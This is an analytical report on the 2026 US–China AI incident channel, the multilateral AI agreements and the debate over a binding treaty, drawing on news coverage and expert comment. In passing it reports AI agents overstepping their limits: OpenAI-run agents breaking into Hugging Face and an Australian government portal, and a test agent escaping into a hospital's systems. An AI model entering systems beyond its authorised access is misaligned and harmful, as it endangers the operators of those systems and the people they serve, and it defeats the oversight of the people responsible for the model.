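Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that by Thursday, China's commerce ministry was describing the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries. That morning Trump wrote online that AI would be a big topic at his summit with Xi, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too. Hours later, standing next to Trump at the White House, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg concludes that the administration's private diplomacy did not match its public position, because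 Trump was rejecting guardrails the same week his treasury secretary proposed one.

### Two texts of one agreement

The two governments published separate documents rather than a joint one. The White House posted a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on 25 September, Washington time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) in English about seven hours later. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the fact sheet's passage on AI.

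| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | An agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |
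| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned; the text uses "AI" |

The two governments' texts describe the channel in almost identical words. This suggests that officials had negotiated the sentence, and it makes the commitment hard for either government to deny later. Both governments wrote that they would establish the channel, so it did not yet exist when they published the texts.

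The dates differ slightly, so an exchange in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, probably because the New York talks counted as the first.

On 29 September Trump signed an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the US government, CCTV News reported, while Chinese officials went on saying AI. The difference is probably trivial in everyday use, but it could cause trouble in an agreement that imposes duties. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting a stray agent could argue that the agent was nowhere near that level. Negotiators could prevent this with one line stating that the two terms mean the same thing.

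### What the texts leave open

The whole agreement on the channel is one sentence long. Bessent's proposal of 20 September included a rough threshold for notification: the incident should matter for national security. Neither published text includes that threshold. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. The table compares four gaps in the agreement with the terms of older ones.

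| Left open in September 2026 | How an older agreement dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Which incidents to report | The 1971 accidents agreement lists three kinds of event |
| Who sits at each end | The 1987 agreement creates a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital |
| How fast to report or reply | The 2015 rules for the US–China defence link ask for a written reply within 24 hours |
| What companies must do | The nuclear agreements did not need a rule, because governments controlled the weapons |

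If A and B had only a sentence like this one to rely on in the hospital case, officials in A would have to decide whether the escape counted as an incident and then find out whom to call in B. They would probably use the embassy, as they would have without the agreement.

Like the US–China agreement of 2026, the 1963 hotline memorandum was short and did not list triggers, but it set practical rules for running the line. The US and China have not published equivalent rules, though they may have settled some in private.

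Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks a warning should reach both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear weapons control systems or similarly important infrastructure. Paul Triolo, the consultant who wants domestic reporting rules first, expects that each side will need dedicated technical staff, who could work in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator.

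It is also unclear which ministries would be in charge. The think-tank designs for a hotline favour foreign ministries and AI regulators, but the officials who proposed and discussed this one handle trade and finance. Bessent and He already know each other and meet often, which is an advantage, but they also negotiate tariffs. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Treasury also helped draft the latest chip restrictions. A trade dispute could therefore affect the incident channel faster than it would if engineers ran it.

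The largest gap is the role of companies. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the New York talks that the Americans wanted to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Neither September text mentions laboratories. Some in the industry would like such a line. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in the CCTV News report that the company had discussed a basic "red telephone" between the two countries.

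### The road to Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said they had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He warned against "illusions about the differences" between them.

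Exchanging test methods could give both governments a similar idea of what a dangerous model looks like. It is also delicate, because a good test for hacking skill contains examples of difficult hacks, and its designers have to know what the best models can already do. American officials could share the general procedure, such as testing before release and again after each major update, without sharing the test itself.

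On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met three days later at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The meeting was friendly, and AI was on the agenda despite the new rules.

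According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. According to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it would be good to have at least minimal limits, but when asked what the minimum was, he replied that they had not discussed definitions.

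### Did they agree on humans in military decisions?

Bessent was more specific the next day, when he told CNBC, an American business channel, that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he listed this among the main achievements of the trip.

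VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. The Global Times account includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention military decisions. As of 20 November, according to NDTV, the United States had not yet published its own account of the meeting.

Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly. A leader can agree to something over lunch that his officials later leave out of the record, perhaps because the military has not approved it. The lack of a Chinese account still matters, because a government can easily disregard a commitment that only the other side has announced. After Lima, by contrast, each government published its own statement of the nuclear commitment.

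Bessent's own wording also varied. His first version covered any military decision made by AI, but later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An armed drone that chose and fired at a small boat by itself would violate the first rule, but perhaps not the second if a person had ordered the patrol. The second is far easier for both militaries to accept, because neither is likely to let software start a war by itself.

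Military plans in both countries make the broader version hard to believe. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions and let it act before its opponents. Liao supports the idea of clear limits. Without them, he expects commanders under pressure to start relying on the machine's recommendations. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that governments should develop them before an accident forces them to.

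A rule on human involvement would be hard to verify, but the incident channel could help a little. If a drone fired without permission, the government that owned it could use the channel to report this, and a shared rule would give the other government a reason to expect the report.

### Is the channel working?

Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said in the CCTV News report of 5 October that he understood the channel was already operating. He follows US–China relations closely and may have heard this from officials. But in his speech five weeks later, Bessent described only an agreement to set up the channel, and press reports in mid-November said the two governments were still developing it. An AFP explainer in The Straits Times said the leaders would try to bring the idea "closer to fruition" in Shenzhen.

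Both accounts could be true if Rudd meant that the officials responsible had begun talking to each other. Bessent's staff and He's staff can presumably exchange messages about an AI incident today, but that does not mean they have an agreed form or duty officers available around the clock. The public evidence suggests that the governments had agreed on a channel but not finished it.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. The leaders talked about AI on 19 November, and either government could count that as the exchange, though a separate session between officials would be closer to what the September texts describe. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still carried a caption saying the next dialogue was due that month, and did not mention a session in Shenzhen.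 A quiet meeting in the last week of November would have met the deadline, and the two governments might have had reasons not to publicise it.

### What each side wants

The American government wants to avoid a crisis that starts with a misunderstanding, and the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents showed how one might begin. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP he thinks Trump also feels freer to approve talks because the president believes the United States is ahead. By the same logic, Trump might become less willing to talk if a Chinese company took the lead.

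Trump does not want to share America's technological lead, which limits how much his officials can reveal in an incident report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, set a second limit when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. A channel that only carries warnings stays within that limit, but a shared rule on testing models might not.

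Bessent treats safety talks and the AI race as separate matters. According to Frudd, he said in the CNBC interview that the United States must stay ahead and that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. The second claim is too broad, since agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal months earlier. It could also make Chinese officials less willing to report an accident involving a Chinese model, if they expect Washington to blame Chinese models for every attack.

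China has its own reasons to take part. Roytburg observes that Xi's language about human control lets Beijing appear responsible while Trump speaks against regulation. Good relations with Trump may also slow the spread of export controls. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needs to stop the "spiral" of new restrictions and that Trump is Xi's best hope of doing so. Some Chinese experts also care about the risks themselves. One, whose views are summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, warns that another country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps, including a way to communicate about incidents.

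The dispute over chips is the main limit on the Chinese side. In September, one of Xi's top requests was for the United States to loosen its chip controls, but the United States kept the subject out of the AI talks and tightened the controls in November. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier model, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

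So far, China has not publicly made the incident channel conditional on chips. It agreed to the channel in September without getting any concession on them, and it promised more cooperation on AI three days after the November restrictions. This is mildly encouraging, given that China cut off military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. But China was also getting other benefits, including an extended trade truce and lower tariffs on $30 billion of its exports. Nobody knows whether it would keep answering AI warnings without them.

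### The most they can manage, or a start

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can allow, according to VOA. He said the race is so close that both governments are wary of limits that might decide the winner. Zhu Feng, a scholar of international relations at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but told NDTV that it would not change America's basic decision to compete with China.

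Other analysts see this as a beginning. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considers a conversation about risk the easiest place to start, because each side could explain which dangers worry it and what it can do about them at home without asking the other for anything. Abiri, the Caixin commentator, wants the governments to move on to what developers must do before they release a system.

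These views conflict less than they seem to, because McGuire is discussing how much the two governments will promise, and Sisson and Bresnick are discussing what officials can do with a small promise. The missing details of the channel are mostly administrative. Naming an office, agreeing on a form and testing the line every week would not reduce either country's lead. If the governments fail to do even this, the limit McGuire describes is lower than the September agreement suggested. Abiri's proposal is harder, because a rule on releases would directly affect the race between the two countries.

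Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20), a group of large economies. The September texts record only that each leader intends to attend the other's summit, and they set no task on AI for the meeting. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, so any progress on the channel would have to come from the two leaders' own meeting. Trade will take up much of their time, since the tariff truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They would still have time to name the two offices that will answer the line.

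## Multilateral agreements on AI and the dispute over a binding treaty

The channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out every other government, including those whose hospital systems an American or Chinese AI agent might enter. Groups of states have made their own agreements on AI since 2023. The table shows which are legally binding and how far each one addresses the safety of frontier models.

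| Agreement | Who joined | Binding? | Frontier model safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signatories include the US, Britain and the EU | Yes, for states that ratify, once it is in force | Indirectly, through duties to manage risk |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | Yes, as a shared worry |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No | Yes, as a promise to work on risk thresholds |
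| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | No | Hardly |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No | Hardly |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Ten founding members, without China | No | Yes, through joint tests |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | No | The panel studies it |
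| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 29 signatories | Probably, on how the organisation runs | No known rules |
| G20 AI Prosperity Compact (2026) | Voluntary signatories | No | No |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first treaty devoted to AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed that day along with six other European states, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. China took no part in the drafting. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, fewer than five had done so.

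Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law at every stage from design to retirement. They must take measures to identify and reduce risks, and give people a way to complain if an AI system violates their rights. They must also consider a moratorium or ban on uses that they judge incompatible with the convention's values. Each party reports on its progress to a conference of all the parties.

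The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies working for them, but its rules for other companies are much looser. A government can either apply the same rules to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it has to declare which it has chosen. This was a compromise after American negotiators pushed for a version that covered companies only if a government opted in.

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

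In the hospital case, the convention would have been little help that night. The agent was part of a laboratory test, so A's lawyers would first have to decide whether the test fell under the research exemption. The laboratory is a private company, so its duties would depend on what A had declared. The convention asks parties to exchange useful information where appropriate, but it sets no deadline and doesn't oblige A to call B. It might have helped earlier if it had led A to pass a law on how laboratories manage risk.

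### Summits and safety institutes

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognises that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers promised to work on thresholds for severe risks. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. These company promises are the closest any summit has come to limiting frontier models, but no government can enforce them.

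Later hosts broadened the subject, and signatures became easier to get. The Paris statement of February 2025 was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused to sign it, and Britain said it did not sufficiently address global governance and national security. A year later in New Delhi, the United States signed again, but the declaration was voluntary and focused on access and development. The United States and China have therefore signed two statements in common, the first of which was stronger on safety.

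The network of AI safety institutes is less visible and possibly more useful. Government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, founded it in November 2024 to compare methods for testing models. In their first joint test, small differences in how the institutes ran the same exercise changed the results. Such differences would be a serious problem for a treaty that required American and Chinese inspectors to agree that a model was safe, and it is better to find them in a technical exercise than in a dispute. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that her country would publish best practice on evaluations at the network's July meeting, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). China's absence limits what the network can do for a treaty, because the United States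 and China most need a common test and are not developing one together.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every member state. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

The panel presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its findings. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. Policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This makes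 the report easier for rival governments to accept, but it also leaves them free to draw opposite conclusions.

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In six months of consultations beforehand, governments ranked building capacity in poorer countries first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A country with no large data centres and few AI engineers may reasonably see exclusion from the technology as a more immediate danger than losing control of it.

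The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and no negotiated text. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits.
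- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and especially children, throughout a system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Frontier models are not among the four, although a session co-chair recalls in a United Nations transcript that Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. The next session is in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The UN presents the Dialogue as an annual event, but participants at a Brookings forum noted that its mandate so far covers only that one further meeting.

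### A Chinese organisation and an American supply chain

China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the APEC leaders' summit in South Korea, which Trump did not attend. Xi said it could set governance rules and make AI a public good, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that Chinese officials present it mainly as a way to cooperate on innovation. It could set safety rules later, but the United States has no plans to join, so those rules would not apply to most frontier models.

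The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare minerals. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Its founding declaration is not binding and concerns who can be trusted in the supply chain. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Any agreement to control chips would need several of the signatories, but they joined to maintain the supply of chips among themselves.

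### What the laboratories asked for

On 23 September 2026, two days before the US–China channel became public, France brought AI company heads to the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. He also wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing new weaknesses among governments, infrastructure operators and engineers, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These systems and channels would be close to a multilateral AI hotline.

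Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further and suggested three areas for agreement: narrow bans that every country could support, such as one on using AI to build biological weapons; ways for states to verify what frontier models can do; and common standards for testing them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits these weapons however a country develops them, so a new ban would add something only if it specified what governments must require of AI companies. Verification would be a larger step, but earlier negotiators on biological weapons failed to establish it.

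In an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had called for outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In a second part in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

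Governments have reasons to be wary of this advice. Rules written with the leading companies might favor those companies. In June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also asked the G7, a group of rich democracies, for a narrower coalition led by the US. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Canada supported the idea. That proposal is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later appeal to the Council's members to put aside their differences.

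Bengio rejected the companies' explanation for why they keep racing. He told the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that companies had chosen it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He may be right about the companies as a group, but a single company that stops still loses ground to the others, which is why both he and Amodei want governments involved.

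Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July because the model had fewer restrictions than American ones (Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026)). A treaty that made all models refuse dangerous requests could therefore also deny some defenders the help they need during an attack. Exceptions for approved defenders would help large organisations more than small ones, which would be less likely to get approval before an attack.

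### Washington's objection

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, replied in the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure". He argued that countries should keep their sovereignty over AI and not hand responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He also offered allies a share in the benefits. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and that the United States would watch AI through its own Justice Department (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

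Trump repeated the objection at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Some reports have "robust" instead of "globalist", but "globalist" is probably right because Asianet Newsable, which quotes the speech at length, also has it, and Trump had used the word at the UN.

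The word matters because someone who opposes "globalist" regulation could still accept a strict deal between two governments, while someone who opposes "robust" regulation could not. In the same speech, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. After meeting Xi, he told NBC that minimal joint limits would be good. He seems to think that Washington may agree on rules with Beijing if it chooses, but no international body should make them.

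The serious argument behind this is that a global body might restrict the leading country on the votes of countries that give up little, and that it could not easily check what happens in Chinese data centres. These concerns are about who makes the rules and whether others will keep them. They do not show that the United States would be safe without any rules, and they apply much less to a treaty with inspections and an American veto.

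### Beijing's terms

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should form a consensus-based global governance system as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency procedures. He attacked "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and said that some powers sought "digital hegemony". He also asked countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

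These positions suit China's interests. A consensus rule would let it block anything it disliked, developing countries make up most of the UN's members, and open models help a country that is slightly behind. The same could be said of Washington's dislike of UN rules, and an interested party can still have a good proposal. The practical problem is that consensus becomes very hard with so many members. If each government is 95 per cent likely to accept a text, and they decide independently, the chance that all *n* accept is

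0.95ⁿ

That is about 90 per cent for two governments and 34 per cent for the 21 members of the G20, but about 1 in 20,000 for the 193 members of the UN. Real governments follow each other, and negotiators change the text to win them over, so the true figures would be higher. Even so, texts that everyone signs tend to be ones that require little of anyone, like the four points from Geneva.

China has not offered a limit on training or joined the call to slow down. Fu asked countries to give development and security equal weight, a formula Chinese officials often use. A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated it on 15 September and called the UN the main channel for AI governance (Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). According to the article, the two Chinese companies were expected to brief the Council, but Xinhuanet's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*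 (2026) lists only Bengio and the three Western company heads as invited speakers. The Council therefore heard about the danger from three Western companies but none from China, the country whose restraint Washington most doubts.

China may be more flexible about the forum than its UN speeches suggest. On 23 October Wang Yi, its top diplomat, said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A two-country process seems close to the small clique that Fu condemned, but it might also be the only procedure that Trump would accept.

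Russia took a third position in the Security Council. Its representative said that each state should decide for itself how humans should control AI, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Russia, like the United States and China, can veto Council resolutions, so the Council cannot impose a binding rule on AI that any of the three opposes.

### Burnham's compact

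Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has tried to find a way between these positions. He told the UN on 22 September that he would put AI "at the heart" of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and seek "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). On 30 November he gave a committee of MPs more details. He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit there on 27–28 November 2027, based on four safeguards:

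- People stay in control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how companies manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in medicine.

The second and third could become real duties, since someone can check whether a company filed a report or admitted an evaluator. The first needs a definition before anyone can tell whether a country has kept it. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

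Politico spoke to officials and industry figures about the plan in early December, and Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) gives a detailed account of its report. Few of those interviewed know what form the compact will take. Some foresee standards that the companies largely police themselves, followed by a formal global agreement that the United States, China or both would probably resist. An MP from Burnham's party called the approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted. No separate session on technology is planned for Miami. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, expects only a high-level statement there, with the detailed work starting in 2027.

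Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, yet his summit takes place that month. Work on standards could start at once, but if software agents' abilities double every four to seven months, as the UN panel reports, they would double about two or three times between his speech and the summit.

A G20 compact would be a political commitment, because the group has no power to make law. Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)). This led to new international standards in December 2010 on how much capital banks must hold, which most large economies wrote into national law although no treaty required it. But governments had just paid heavily to rescue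 their banks, and banks needed access to each other's markets. An AI laboratory can sell its services abroad without opening a branch there, and no AI accident has yet cost governments a comparable amount.

In September 2026, under the American presidency, G20 members agreed to be cautious about creating new AI regulators, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), published at the same meeting, is a voluntary pledge to train workers, with a blank space for the signatory's name, and does not address frontier safety.

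Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). This avoids British rules that no one else follows. But Burnham would be asking other governments to make developers report incidents when Britain has no dedicated law requiring it. He could strengthen his case by passing one first.

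His claim to be an honest broker also has limits. In the UN speech where he made it, he also announced an AI alliance with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, and Britain has since signed the November declaration on technology supply chains. Chinese officials may see him as being on one side, though his ties to the United States might give him a better chance of persuading its government.

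### Does a hotline lead to a treaty?

Supporters of the US–China channel hope that it will lead to a broader agreement, while some sceptics fear that it will let both governments avoid a treaty. Supporters usually cite the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963. The two countries signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August and limited their long-range missiles in 1972.

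The hotline cannot have helped negotiators agree on the test ban treaty. Talks had begun in 1958, and the treaty was signed more than three weeks before the hotline started working. The Cuban missile crisis probably led to both. In the nine years before the missile limits, the Soviet Union increased its intercontinental missiles from about 100 to about 1,500. The accidents agreement and the satellite upgrade of 1971 grew out of the missile talks, so in that case work on a treaty improved the hotline.

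Other channels have led to even less.

| Channel | Opened | Binding limits on weapons or technology that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 1963 | A partial test ban in 1963 and missile limits in 1972 |
| India–Pakistan military hotline | 1971 | None on arsenals |
| US–China leaders' line | 1998 | None |
| US–China defence link | 2008 | None |
| US–Russia cyber links | 2013 | None |
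| US–China cybercrime hotline | 2016 | None |

India and Pakistan supplemented their hotline with other agreements. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. They later agreed to announce missile tests and to report nuclear accidents. Their arsenals grew throughout this period. The US–China channel, if it survives, seems most likely to develop the same way, with more notices and better procedures but no limit on what either side builds.

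The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on nuclear limits because they could check them. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. By 1972 both could count missile silos by satellite, and the Soviet Union had caught up enough to accept a freeze. Satellites cannot count AI training runs, so a limit on AI would depend much more on inspectors.

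Disagreement over inspections has also ended negotiations. From 1995 governments spent more than six years drafting a protocol to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would endanger national security and company secrets while failing to catch cheats. AI laboratories and governments could raise nearly the same objections to an AI treaty. Talks on autonomous weapons have stalled at an earlier stage. Governments began discussing them at the UN in 2014, and by the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a treaty or on how much human control a weapon needs.

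Chernobyl is a better precedent for moving from warnings to rules. Governments adopted the notification convention five months after the accident and the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. The 1994 treaty binds its parties to basic safety principles and requires them to submit reports for other countries to review, but it sets no detailed technical limits and has no penalties. Governments took eight years after the accident to adopt it, in an industry where designs change slowly.

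The fear that a channel would replace a treaty is also hard to support from this record. A channel can displace a treaty only if governments were ready to negotiate one, and in most of these cases there is little sign that they were. Washington and Beijing were not discussing a limit on training in September 2026 either. The risk would be greater after a serious accident, when public pressure for a treaty is strongest and leaders could point to the hotline as proof that they had acted. Kratsios warned that dialogue must not drift toward global governance, which suggests that some officials would like to go no further than the channel.

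### What middle powers can do alone

Countries such as Britain, France, Canada, Japan and India cannot limit frontier AI by restraining themselves. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else. Middle powers will not close the gap soon by spending more. Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China*, and no coalition of middle powers could come close.

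Middle powers could still write an AI treaty without the United States and China, as other countries have done with weapons. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines gained more than 160 parties, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Production and trade fell sharply, even among some countries that had not joined. But in 2025, five European parties on or near Russia's border decided to leave once they felt threatened. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has had less effect because no nuclear-armed state has joined. Frontier AI models are more like nuclear weapons than landmines in this respect, because a few countries make them and consider them vital. An AI ban among middle powers would therefore mostly bind governments that weren't going to train such models anyway.

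Expertise gives the institutes more influence. Other governments took an interest in Britain's institute after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model. If several institutes ran the same tests and published the results, an American or Chinese developer would find the results harder to dismiss. But the institutes depend on companies for access, and a company can withdraw it, or its government can tell it to do so. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation on testing, according to Smout and Piper in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*. A bank regulator could support this by barring banks from using a model that no institute had tested.

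Parts of the chip supply chain are also in these countries. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Those governments could demand safety rules in return for exports, but they are unlikely to use that power against the United States. Both rely on it for their defence, and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, while South Korea signed Pax Silica's November declaration.

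Middle powers may have the most leverage as customers. A group of them could require any company that sells AI services to their citizens to report to their governments within 72 hours when one of its agents enters a system on their territory. The rule would bind companies, so the United States and China would not have to sign anything. A company might threaten to leave a single small market, but it would lose much more by leaving a dozen at once. The rule could not stop an agent or slow a training run, and an American company might wait for its own government's permission before reporting. But in August it would have given Australia an earlier warning of the Medicare breach.
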